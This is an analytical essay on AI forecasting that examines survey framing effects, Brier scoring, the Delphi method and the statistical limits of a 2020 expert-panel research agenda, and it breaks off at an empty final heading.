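# Research agendas for AI forecasting: what a structured set of questions can and cannot achieve

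## What AI forecasting is and why it lacks a common direction

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what effects. It is about as old as AI itself. Researchers at the Dartmouth conference of the 1950s, where the field began, answered a poll about future progress, and the computer scientist Donald Michie ran a survey after a lecture in the early 1970s. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted twelve major surveys since 2006. Governments want forecasts so they can time regulation, companies so they can plan investment, and AI safety researchers so they can decide which problems are urgent.

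Forecasters use two broad types of methods, judgmental and statistical. Judgmental methods draw on people's opinions, collected through surveys, tournaments or markets. Statistical methods draw on data, for example by fitting a curve to past test scores and extending it.

### Forecasts, targets and scores

A forecast attaches a probability, a date or a range to something nobody knows yet, called the forecasting target. "AI will transform programming" is a poor target because people will still be arguing in five years about whether it happened. "An AI system will score at least 60% on a named programming benchmark by the end of 2027" is better, where a benchmark is a standard set of test problems. But it still needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding the outcome. These should cover whether a score counts if a company reports it for its own model, how many attempts the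 system may make, and which version of the benchmark applies if its maintainers swap in harder problems. Without such rules, two forecasters who agree about AI can give different probabilities because they interpret the question differently.

Building on earlier work by the governance researcher Allan Dafoe, Gruetzemacher and colleagues want a forecasting target to be well defined, objectively measurable, probable in the near term, and informative to decision-makers. Chess nearly met these criteria. In 1995 the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess has an agreed rating scale and public matches that settle the question. General machine intelligence has neither, which may be why most earlier AI forecasts did badly.

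Once a question resolves, anyone can score the forecast. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance. If it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, so the 80% forecaster does better by 0.21 if the event happens and worse by 0.39 if it doesn't. If the true chance is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Because the errors are squared, this is lowest when q equals p, so forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by reporting more or less confidence than they have.

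A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance occur. Checking calibration takes many resolved questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of ten unrelated events an 80% chance will still see seven or fewer happen about one time in three, so a record of seven out of ten is weak evidence for or against calibration. Calibration alone also doesn't make forecasts useful. A weather forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

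### Research agendas and question sets

"A set of forecasting questions" can mean either a research agenda or a question set. A research agenda is an ordered list of questions about how to forecast AI. One question in the 2020 agenda, for example, is how to assess the quality of a benchmark's signal. A question set is a list of future events or quantities that people forecast, such as the best score on a coding benchmark at the end of a given year, or the growth rate of the US economy in 2030.

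A research agenda helps researchers choose projects and funders choose grants. Studies answer its questions slowly, if at all, and there is no set date on which the answers can be judged right or wrong, so Brier scores do not apply to them. A question set is for people who need forecasts. It can also be used to build track records, because properly written questions eventually resolve. But a good score on a question set does not show that the questions were worth asking.

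In practice, research agendas and sets of forecasting questions depend on each other. The 2020 agenda includes the problem of how to break abstract AI technologies down into more forecastable targets. To study this, Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an experiment in forecasting the top score on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, on a fixed date, using the sizes of the largest trained model and the largest cleaned dataset as inputs. Answering the question about method therefore requires an ordinary forecasting question with a date. Question sets also need an agenda, because people who write them without one will tend to drift towards whatever is easy to resolve.

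The field has never had an agreed list of either kind. In 2020 Gruetzemacher and colleagues found no published consensus about its direction and believed their agenda was the first attempted. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues still judged the field's infrastructure immature in a 2026 review from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

### One survey, two dates

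AI forecasting lacks a common direction in large part because forecasters predict different things. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level ability. One requires a system to do most economically valuable work, another requires it to match a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and a third requires social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters keep adding other targets. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when there will be a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. Their date, 2027 barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, is not directly comparable with forecasts for AGI.

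Forecasters also differ in which stage of AI's development or adoption they are predicting. A capability can exist inside one company well before it is widely used, and it can be widely used before it shows up in productivity or employment figures. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

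The best-known demonstration of how much the choice of target matters is a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. It had 2,778 respondents, all researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and they made up about 15% of those the team could reach. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the results in a journal in October 2025. AI Impacts asked about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

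The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation in 2116.

This forecast seems inconsistent. An occupation is either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come at about the same time as HLMI or earlier, but the forecast puts it 69 years later. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

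AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the survey team's own account, explains that 1,714 participants got the HLMI question and 774 others got the full-automation question. Since the assignment was random, the gap between their answers very probably comes from the questions and not from the people. The survey cannot show that individual researchers contradicted themselves, although people often retell the result that way, because nobody knows how one person would have answered both questions.

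Grace and colleagues say they do not know which features of the questions produced the different answers, but they point to two differences besides the definitions. The HLMI question alone told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the full-automation question followed a series of questions about particular jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher, and an occupation that the respondent thought would be among the last to be automated. Respondents who had just tried to name such an occupation would have had a hard case in mind when they reached the general question. In an earlier preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggested that respondents may have associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work, or may have considered adoption despite the instruction not to. The second misreading is easy to make.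 Sarma and colleagues themselves describe full automation as requiring economic deployment, and at one point they give the survey's HLMI an older, much easier definition, which requires only that machines match a typical human worker in most professions.

Answers varied with the wording of the question even when the event being forecast was the same. Half the HLMI group were given probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked for the number of years until each. The other half were given numbers of years (10, 20 and 40) and asked for the probabilities. Those who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The published estimate of 2047 gives equal weight to both versions. The team also asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it, then projected that rate forward. The median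 projection was 19 years.

The team arrived at 2047 by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year when the average crossed 50%. Reports commonly call this date a median, but it is not a typical respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. The date for full automation is especially sensitive to these, because half the respondents gave probabilities only for years up to 2073, and their probabilities for later years come from the fitted curves.

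The preprint by Grace and colleagues treats these effects as evidence that the forecasts are inaccurate, which seems right. It also cites a related study with a more extreme result, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

AI Impacts ran a newer round of the survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. The 50% dates had moved to 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation. Both are earlier than before, but they are still 56 years apart, and the survey team still cannot explain the gap.

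### Other causes of fragmentation

AI forecasters have had little chance to compare their methods by checking whose predictions come true. The targets that people care about most lie years ahead, and AGI has no precedent, so no expert has a track record of predicting it. Questions with short deadlines do resolve, but the results may not show which of the rival views is more accurate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, looked at a set of forecasts about 2025 and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later, though the second group scored slightly better.

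Longer records have begun to show at least whether forecasts of AI progress have been too high or too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (generalists with unusually accurate records in earlier tournaments) and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is evidence about who judged the recent pace of progress correctly, but it is weaker evidence about who is right on 2040, because much of the argument about long timelines concerns whether progress on benchmarks will carry over into the wider world.

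Benchmarks make the shortage of track records worse because they stop distinguishing between systems as scores approach the maximum. A forecast can also become outdated before its target date. In a survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems. That result did not quite settle the forecast, because the problem set changes and later scores could be lower.

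Much of the work has also been hard to find. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention earlier forecasting efforts that were never published, and note that little of the work on mapping possible paths to advanced AI was publicly known. More has become public since then, but mostly on organisations' blogs, discussion forums and prediction platforms rather than in the indexed journals where a newcomer would look. The most useful facts may still be inside the AI companies, which are best placed to know how much AI is speeding up their own research. The AI Impacts team also thinks its latest survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where the team finds people to survey.

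Funders and platforms may also influence AI forecasting. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" report, which for years was the most influential model of AI timelines, and has funded large surveys. Two forecasting platforms, Metaculus and Manifold, host many of the public questions. Each question there needs criteria that will let it resolve, so staff and users have to define the target more narrowly. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates. None of this shows that funders bias the answers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes that money for such work has been easy to find and that she sees little incentive to please anyone. Funders and platforms more likely affect which questions people ask, but there is hardly any evidence on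 that either way.

Finally, the people who could pool their knowledge belong to different professions, each with its own outlets and its own idea of a good question. Machine-learning researchers build benchmarks and forecast capabilities. Economists study how technologies spread and affect growth and wages. Technology forecasting is an older discipline with its own methods, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted that its leading journal had published few broad studies of AI. Generalist forecasters learned to forecast by working on geopolitical questions.

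It is unclear how much this last division matters. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put the same questions to economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public, and found more disagreement within the groups than between them. Other comparisons show wider gaps. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found those in universities more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than those at the leading companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by Anthropic, one of those companies, in which 91% of its staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. But 25 interviews are few, and comparing one AI company's staff with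 the general public is close to comparing the two extremes of opinion.

### The case for variety

A single direction would not necessarily make the field better off. No method of forecasting AI has proved itself, so a single agenda could commit everyone to the same mistake. If the whole field had adopted the full-automation question in 2016, the standard expert date would have been in the 2130s. Sarma and colleagues recommend more variety and would bring in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. They also argue that when surveys, markets and models based on computing power all move towards earlier dates, the agreement is stronger evidence because the methods are independent. That is a fair point but easy to overstate, because the people who trade in the markets read the surveys, and everyone sees the same new AI models come out.

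Shared definitions could also resolve only part of the disagreement, because some of it is about facts. The clearest evidence comes from Karger and colleagues, who wrote three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked experts for economic forecasts under each, so that everyone was picturing roughly the same technology. The experts still disagreed, most widely under rapid progress. Karger and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes to different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less of it to different beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

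METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that people similarly accept measurements of how well AI can do AI research but draw very different conclusions from them. Better wording would not have resolved either disagreement. It did let Karger and colleagues see where the experts disagreed, which asking each expert for a date would not have shown.

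## How a panel of experts drew up the 2020 research agenda

Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to give AI forecasting a direction by asking experienced people which questions researchers should work on first. They used a version of the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Delphi has a reputation for producing expert consensus, which, as Khodyakov (2023) notes, people often use as a substitute for evidence where none exists. But the 2020 study used only part of the technique, and the panel probably reached consensus on little beyond the view that AI forecasting is, or could become, a well-defined field of research.

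### The Delphi technique

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method around 1950, and Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer added its repeated rounds in 1953. Dalkey admits in *The Delphi Method* (1969) that the name is somewhat misleading, since the procedure is nothing like an oracle.

The aim was to pool what a group knows without the drawbacks of a meeting. According to Dalkey, the person who talks most in a meeting has a large influence on the outcome, even though how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. People also spend time on their own interests instead of the problem, and they feel pressure to agree with the majority. Anonymous questionnaires reduce these problems. Panelists cannot defer to a famous colleague if they don't know who gave each answer, and they can change their minds without embarrassment.

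*Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) lists four necessary features of the Delphi method: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answers. In the classical procedure, the first round is open, and panelists say which issues they think matter. The organisers, known as facilitators, merge these into a questionnaire. In the second round, panelists give numerical answers, and the facilitators send back a summary, usually the median (the middle answer) and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. From the third round on, panelists can revise their answers, and anyone whose answer falls outside that range may have to explain why.

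Suppose five experts think a technology will arrive in 2028, 2030, 2032, 2040 and 2060. All of them learn that the median is 2032. The expert who said 2060 can then choose an earlier date or give an anonymous reason for keeping it, which might persuade some of the others to change theirs. The rounds continue until the answers settle, and the median or mean of the last round becomes the group's answer. The experts may still disagree, and Rowe and Wright think it would be a mistake to run extra rounds to force a consensus when people have good reasons to differ.

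### How accurate Delphi is

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers already knew the answers. In 1968 Dalkey's team at RAND paid students, mainly from UCLA, to estimate quantities such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. After a round of feedback, the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. The improvement seems to have come from the feedback, because in two experiments where students answered again without seeing the group's answers, the median improved on 13 questions and got worse on 16.

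Dalkey's explanation was that people who know more tend to stick to their answers. Students who kept their estimates had started closer to the truth, so when the others moved towards the middle, the group's average moved towards the better-informed students. However, the students moved much more strongly towards the group's median than towards the truth, and their answers converged faster than they improved. For the same spread, the group's error was larger after feedback than before it. Close agreement at the end of a Delphi exercise is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than the same agreement among people who have not seen each other's answers.

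Rowe and Wright counted the studies that compared Delphi with averaging separate opinions. Delphi did better in twelve, worse in two and about the same in two, but only five of the twelve reported significant gains without qualification. The other seven found gains that were not significant, or that appeared only on some questions or for some panels. Compared with ordinary group meetings, Delphi did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two, but their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured ways of running a group.

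It is also unclear how far these results apply to panels of experts. Most of the experiments asked students trivia questions and showed them average answers without anyone's reasons, which Rowe and Wright consider a poor test of the method. In one of their own experiments, accuracy improved most when panelists saw each other's reasons, although Dalkey had found no benefit from adding them. Rowe and Wright also cite evidence that expertise is more useful for judging how things stand now than for predicting how they will change. Delphi probably improves somewhat on a plain average when the question has a factual answer, but there is little reason to expect a large improvement.

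RAND also published one of the harshest critiques of the technique, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies, concluded that the technique was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and urged companies and governments to stop using it until someone had tested it properly. Sackman argued that it produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus", because panelists no longer judge independently once they know what the others have said. Sackman also complained that Delphi studies rarely showed what qualified their panelists as experts, and that they gave averages from very small panels without indicating how precise these were, so readers would take small differences between items to be real.

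In the experiments that Rowe and Wright reviewed, feedback usually made the answers more accurate, which is evidence against the broader verdict. The complaint about small panels and missing measures of precision is harder to answer, and it also applies to the 2020 study.

### Using Delphi to set research priorities

Organisations began using Delphi for decisions as well as predictions decades ago, and several professions have since used it to decide what to study. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Delphi studies that drew up research agendas for fields including colorectal surgery, acute kidney injury, art therapy and school counselling. In one study, on school nursing in Florida, participants identified the topics and then ranked them over two rounds. RAND now runs ExpertLens, an online system in which participants see a summary of the group's answers, discuss it anonymously and then answer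 the same questions again. According to RealKM's *Generating evidence using the Delphi method*, researchers have used ExpertLens to develop a national research agenda on suicide prevention.

The accuracy experiments provide little evidence about this kind of use. They tested questions with a correct answer, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965, whereas the importance of research on benchmarks can't be looked up. Dalkey pointed out early on that RAND had tested Delphi only on factual judgments, while organisations were already using it for value judgments, such as how much weight to give each of their objectives.

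Dalkey suggested treating a value judgment as an estimate of a correct answer, then checking whether people behave as if there were one. If there is, their answers should not be scattered arbitrarily and should converge after feedback, and similar panels should reach similar results. He also mentioned some evidence that people converge very little when reporting purely personal values.

These checks seem reasonable for research priorities, although passing them would not prove that the priorities were right, since everyone on a panel of AI forecasters could have the same blind spot. The 2020 study had neither the second round of ratings needed to check convergence nor the second panel needed to check whether similar panels agree.

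### Who took part in 2020

Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 32 people. They looked mainly for experience in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting, and added two specialists in foresight techniques for AI, such as workshops and scenario planning. Six people answered the first email and nine more answered a reminder, making a panel of fifteen.

| Employer | Took part | Did not respond |
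|---|---|---|
| University | 5 | 7 |
| Government | 2 | 0 |
| Industry | 4 | 4 |
| Nonprofit | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 15 | 17 |

Both government invitees, one from the US and one from the EU, took part, as did one of the two foresight specialists. All 17 people who did not respond had published on the topic, but five of the 15 participants had not. All five had helped develop forecasting platforms, such as prediction markets, and were trying to forecast AI progress. The non-respondents also had more citations, with a median of 2,088 against 1,195 for the 10 participants who had published. The two groups were about equal on the h-index, which depends on how many of a researcher's papers have many citations.

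So the panel leaned towards people who make forecasts and build forecasting tools rather than people who write papers about forecasting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge this and say self-selection probably affected the results. They still consider the fifteen panelists broadly representative of the people they invited, and point out that six of the non-respondents were not known to be working on AI forecasting at the time.

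There is no clear sign that the platform developers tilted the scores towards their own tools, since prediction markets and forecasting tournaments both scored below average for importance. But the panel's makeup could have influenced the results in less obvious ways, for example by affecting which questions people proposed.

Fifteen people is a normal size for a Delphi panel. Rowe and Wright recommend between five and twenty, but their advice is about combining opinions to estimate a quantity. Ranking dozens of research questions is more demanding, because neighbouring questions may differ only slightly in importance, and detecting small differences takes many ratings.

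### From open answers to scores

The first questionnaire had four open questions, which participants could answer at any length. The questions were whether forecasting AI progress was, or could be, a well-defined research topic, which questions researchers should prioritise, which methods they should use, and which important topics they were neglecting. Interviews could also have produced questions, with more chance to ask people what they meant.

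Four facilitators then merged the answers. They removed duplicates, turned the neglected topics into questions, and grouped related questions into clusters, usually headed by one general question. They kept every question that anyone had proposed but paraphrased most of them as briefly as possible, and they acknowledge that this lost nuances. They ordered the clusters by how many answers had touched on each, then rearranged them slightly to put related clusters together.

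The facilitators put the results in a shared online document and invited the participants to suggest changes and discuss disagreements anonymously. The team made this stage optional to avoid losing people by asking too much of them. It drew two minor comments. The low response may mean that the participants were satisfied with the summary, or that most of them never read it closely.

Finally, participants used a spreadsheet to rate the questions and methods from 1 to 5 for both importance and feasibility. Five responded within five days, and seven more after a reminder. In total, twelve of the original fifteen took part, which is a good response for a voluntary second round.

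The bigger problem was missing ratings, because the team accepted partial answers to encourage people to respond. Most of the 38 questions in the spreadsheet had eight or nine ratings for importance. The 29 methods had fewer, and three of them had only two. One of those three, the general heading "statistical forecasting techniques", had a mean importance of 3.5, and the published spread shows that one person gave it a 2 and the other a 5. Its mean feasibility was 3, but the two ratings were 1 and 5, so neither was close to the moderate approval that a mean of 3 normally suggests.

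Nobody knows why people left cells blank. They may have run out of time, had no opinion, or not understood the item. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried to correct for the missing ratings but judged their attempts inadequate. They also report inconsistent numbers for hybrid methods, which combine statistics with judgment and ranked highest among the methods. They list six importance ratings for hybrid methods in their results table, but refer to five people in the discussion and two in a footnote.

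While preparing the spreadsheet, someone on the team also accidentally left out the first question on the list, "What are the most important forecasting targets?" Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and say it is unclear how the panel would have scored the question. The omission is unfortunate because the question headed the first cluster, and the facilitators had put the clusters that drew the most answers near the top. It was also the question most directly about what people should forecast, as opposed to how. Participants scored three narrower questions from the same cluster, and all three ranked in the top half for importance, so the missing question could plausibly have scored high too.

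The panel's work ended with the ratings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues then used them to write the agenda, adding concrete projects from their own experience and filling what they saw as gaps. For example, they proposed an experiment in forecasting SuperGLUE scores, which was not among the questions the panel rated.

### Whether the panel reached a consensus

Participants rated the items only once. In a classical Delphi panel, they would then have seen the group's scores and had a chance to revise their answers. Delphi's record therefore lends limited support to the 2020 scores. The experiments in Delphi's favour mostly compare answers given after feedback with answers given before it, or with the average of people who never interacted. The 2020 scores are averages of the kind that Delphi usually outperformed.

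Stopping early had some advantages. Rowe and Wright note that panelists tend to drop out after each round, and three already had. Another round might have left too few people to score anything. It would presumably also have led some people to move their ratings towards the average just because it was the average, a pressure that worried Sackman.

But the ratings were not fully independent either. Before scoring, participants could read a summary in which roughly 60% of the views on methods favoured statistical modelling, 25% favoured judgmental techniques and 15% favoured a mixture. They could also see the clusters in approximate order of popularity. Participants may therefore have influenced each other somewhat, without the chance to reconsider their scores that makes such influence useful in Delphi.

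Gruetzemacher and colleagues use the word "consensus" fairly freely. They see a strong consensus that it is important to know how effective long-term forecasting can be, because seven of the nine people who rated that question gave it at least a 4. Those nine largely agreed, but twelve people returned ratings, and the team had thought 32 worth asking.

On other questions the panel plainly disagreed. One was whether researchers could identify a "minimum viable timeline", such as the date by which there is a 10% chance of strong AI. Its mean importance was 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.51. (The standard deviation measures how far ratings typically lie from their mean, and on a scale from 1 to 5 this is a large one.)

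The facilitators' wording may also have affected the scores. One question was how to develop a broader discipline for measuring AI progress, like psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. It tied for the lowest importance score among the questions, at 3.0. Yet "aggregating into metrics for human comparison" was among the top methods, at 4.2. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that the two items address much the same problem, and that semantics may have kept some important topics from getting the recognition they deserved. Different people may also have rated the two items, since the question received eight ratings and the method only five. In either case, a low score is weak evidence that the panel thought a topic unimportant.

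Many of these problems would have become clear if the panel had seen the scores and rated the items again. Participants could have said that two items meant the same thing, or that they had left one blank because they did not understand it. They could object to the wording during the comment stage, but they had no surprising scores to react to yet.

### How much the order of the questions means

The agenda lists the ten questions rated most important, or eleven because two tied for tenth place. In the 2020 preprint, the top question, on how best to validate forecasts, has a mean rating of 4.62 (standard deviation 0.74, eight ratings). One of the two tied for tenth, on the most probable scenarios for AI development, has a mean of 4.11 (standard deviation 0.78, nine ratings).

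The standard error of a mean indicates how much it would typically vary if the team drew similar raters at random again and again:

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of ratings)

This comes to 0.74 ÷ √8, or about 0.26, for the first question and 0.78 ÷ √9, also 0.26, for the other. The gap between the means is 0.51. If different people had rated each question, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.26² + 0.26²), or about 0.37, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.3 to 1.3. Similar experts could therefore, on average, rate the first question more than a point above the other or slightly below it.

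If everyone who rated these two questions used whole numbers, only one combination of ratings fits each question's numbers. The question on validation would then have received six 5s, a 4 and a 3, and the question on scenarios three 5s, four 4s and two 3s. The scenarios question would have risen from joint tenth to fifth if one of its nine raters had given it one point more, and dropped to joint sixteenth if one had given it a point less.

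Other questions in the upper part of the list are just as sensitive. The fourteen questions ranked fourth to seventeenth have means from 4.26 down to 4.00, a range about as wide as a single standard error. Separating the top ten, as the panel's priorities, from the next six would mean relying on differences of a few hundredths of a point.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because the same twelve people filled in the spreadsheet and many of them must have rated both questions. A proper test would take each person who rated both, subtract one rating from the other, and look at the average difference. That removes the effect of some people being generous with high scores and others being strict. The standard error of the average difference is:

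√((s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂) ÷ n)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations, n is the number of people who rated both questions, and r is the correlation between their ratings of the two questions. The correlation is high when people who rate one question highly also tend to rate the other highly.

Suppose all eight people who rated the validation question also rated the scenarios question, and the means and spreads stayed about the same. If the two sets of ratings were uncorrelated, the standard error of the gap between their means would be 0.38. With a correlation of 0.5 it would be 0.27, and the gap of 0.51 would still fall short of statistical significance. With a correlation of 0.75 it would be 0.19, and the gap would be significant. If high ratings on one question tended to go with low ratings on the other, the standard error would be larger than 0.38. The correlation can't be calculated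 from the published means and standard deviations, and neither can the number of people who rated both questions, which could be anywhere from five to eight.

Even with the paired ratings, two other problems would remain. The highest of 38 noisy means tends to be partly due to chance, so a second panel would probably score the top question somewhat lower. The standard error also assumes random sampling, but these raters chose to take part and chose which cells to fill in. Someone who only wants to know what these raters thought can ignore sampling error, but still has to deal with the blank cells.

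The validation question scored 1.62 points higher than the question about a broader discipline of measurement, which is about three times the standard error of that gap by the same rough method. Comparing the two ends of a long list exaggerates the difference, but it is probably not just noise. The ratings can roughly separate the questions this panel found very important from those it rated lower or disagreed about, but they provide little basis for ranking questions within either group.

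Gruetzemacher and colleagues reply that the work was exploratory. They accept that missing ratings and self-selection limit what anyone can rigorously conclude, but argue that this is not too serious because the document is meant as a starting point and still represents a significant fraction of a small research community. They also warn readers not to treat a low score as a reason to drop a question.

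This is a good defence of the list. Few people were working on AI forecasting in 2020, so it was useful to have fifteen of them write down the questions they thought the field should ask, and none of the statistical problems affects that. The defence is weaker for the ranking, and the preprint sometimes claims more than the defence supports. It says that the scores "clearly indicate" that validating forecasts should be the top research priority, and it ends by describing the whole project as an effort to determine the most important issues objectively.

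Gruetzemacher and colleagues published the agenda in September 2021 in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, a journal they had noted lacked broad studies of AI. They wrote in the preprint's abstract that the field lacked an "objective" overview, but changed the word to "balanced" in the journal version, which is closer to what a panel like this can provide. To say more about the order of the questions, researchers would need either each panelist's individual ratings, which could be anonymized, or a new panel to rate the same list twice.

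## What the 2020 agenda ranked highest, and what a 2026 agenda still asks for

The exact order of the 2020 questions means little, but those near the top were about whether people could trust forecasts of AI progress and how to make them useful to decision-makers. In 2026, Sarma and colleagues included both problems in a new research agenda for RAND, so they evidently thought six years of work had not solved them.

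### The questions near the top

The table lists the eleven questions the panel rated most important, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported them, and the question about long-term forecasting, which narrowly missed the list. Across all the questions, scores averaged 3.83 for importance and 3.35 for feasibility.

| Question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How to validate forecasts of AI progress | 4.62 | 3.84 |
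| How to use forecasts to inform decision-makers | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| Which targets matter for practical, near-term decisions | 4.48 | 3.83 |
| Which performance metrics are relevant and effective | 4.26 | 3.54 |
| How to assess the quality of a benchmark's signal | 4.20 | 3.44 |
| How to identify plausible paths to transformative AI | 4.20 | 2.83 |
| Which AI forecasts could be harmful to publish | 4.17 | 3.99 |
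| How well existing methods forecast technology | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| How to forecast which human tasks machines can automate | 4.12 | 3.36 |
| How to break abstract AI technologies into forecastable targets | 4.11 | 3.64 |
| What the most probable development scenarios are | 4.11 | 2.86 |
| How effective long-term forecasting can be | 4.10 | 2.13 |

The panel considered validating forecasts, or checking them against what happened, both important and fairly practical. In one passage, Gruetzemacher and colleagues mistakenly call it the most feasible question, but seven others scored higher for feasibility. The most feasible, at 4.31, was how to aggregate and report metrics.

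Long-term forecasting had the lowest feasibility score of any question. It scored 1.71 points below validation, a gap of about four standard errors, which is very unlikely to be noise. The obvious difficulty is the wait, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues define long-term forecasts as those that look more than five years ahead. They also note that most old ones were too vague to score. The panel's top question is therefore easiest to answer for forecasts about next year's benchmarks and hardest for forecasts about transformative AI, the forecasts that led many people to want an agenda.

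Gruetzemacher's team suggested a few ways to address this. Researchers could test whether near-term progress can be used to judge longer-term forecasts before they resolve, or build a statistical model of how accuracy falls over longer time horizons. They could also start studies lasting five to ten years, with forecasters who already had good records. A five-year study that began in 2020 would have produced results in 2025, so treating the question as infeasible meant losing useful evidence.

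The panel also thought it would be easier to work out which targets matter for decisions than to get decision-makers to use the forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed showing policy staff and executives old forecasting questions and asking which answers would have helped them. For communicating probabilities, they suggested borrowing from climate and natural-disaster forecasting.

### The methods the panel preferred

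Among the 29 methods, hybrids of statistics and judgment ranked first for importance, at 4.52. Trend extrapolation scored 4.07 for importance and had a high feasibility score of 4.40. The methods most associated with professional forecasters scored below the average importance of 3.64. Prediction markets scored 3.18 and forecasting tournaments 2.99. Calibration training, which is practice at giving probabilities that match how often events happen, came last at 2.79.

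These scores seem inconsistent with the panel's enthusiasm for validation, since tournaments and markets produce the many dated, scorable forecasts that researchers need to validate methods. Some raters may have thought tournaments and markets were unproven for technology, and the high score for studying how well existing methods work supports this reading. The raters also clearly disagreed about prediction markets. Their eight ratings had a standard deviation of 1.59, close to what an even split between enthusiasts and sceptics would produce.

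Gruetzemacher and colleagues were unsure whether the low scores for judgmental methods were right. They noted that the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose books are highly critical of expert judgment, had come to see some value in expert opinion on AI. By 2026, Sarma and colleagues were recommending regular tournaments on AI milestones.

Extrapolation has held up better. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warned that extending a trend line is easy, but finding data from which decision-makers can learn something important is hard. A language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, but in 2020 nobody could say which tasks a model with a given error could do. METR's later work on time horizons, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, is one attempt to address this problem.

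### How the ranking looks with hindsight

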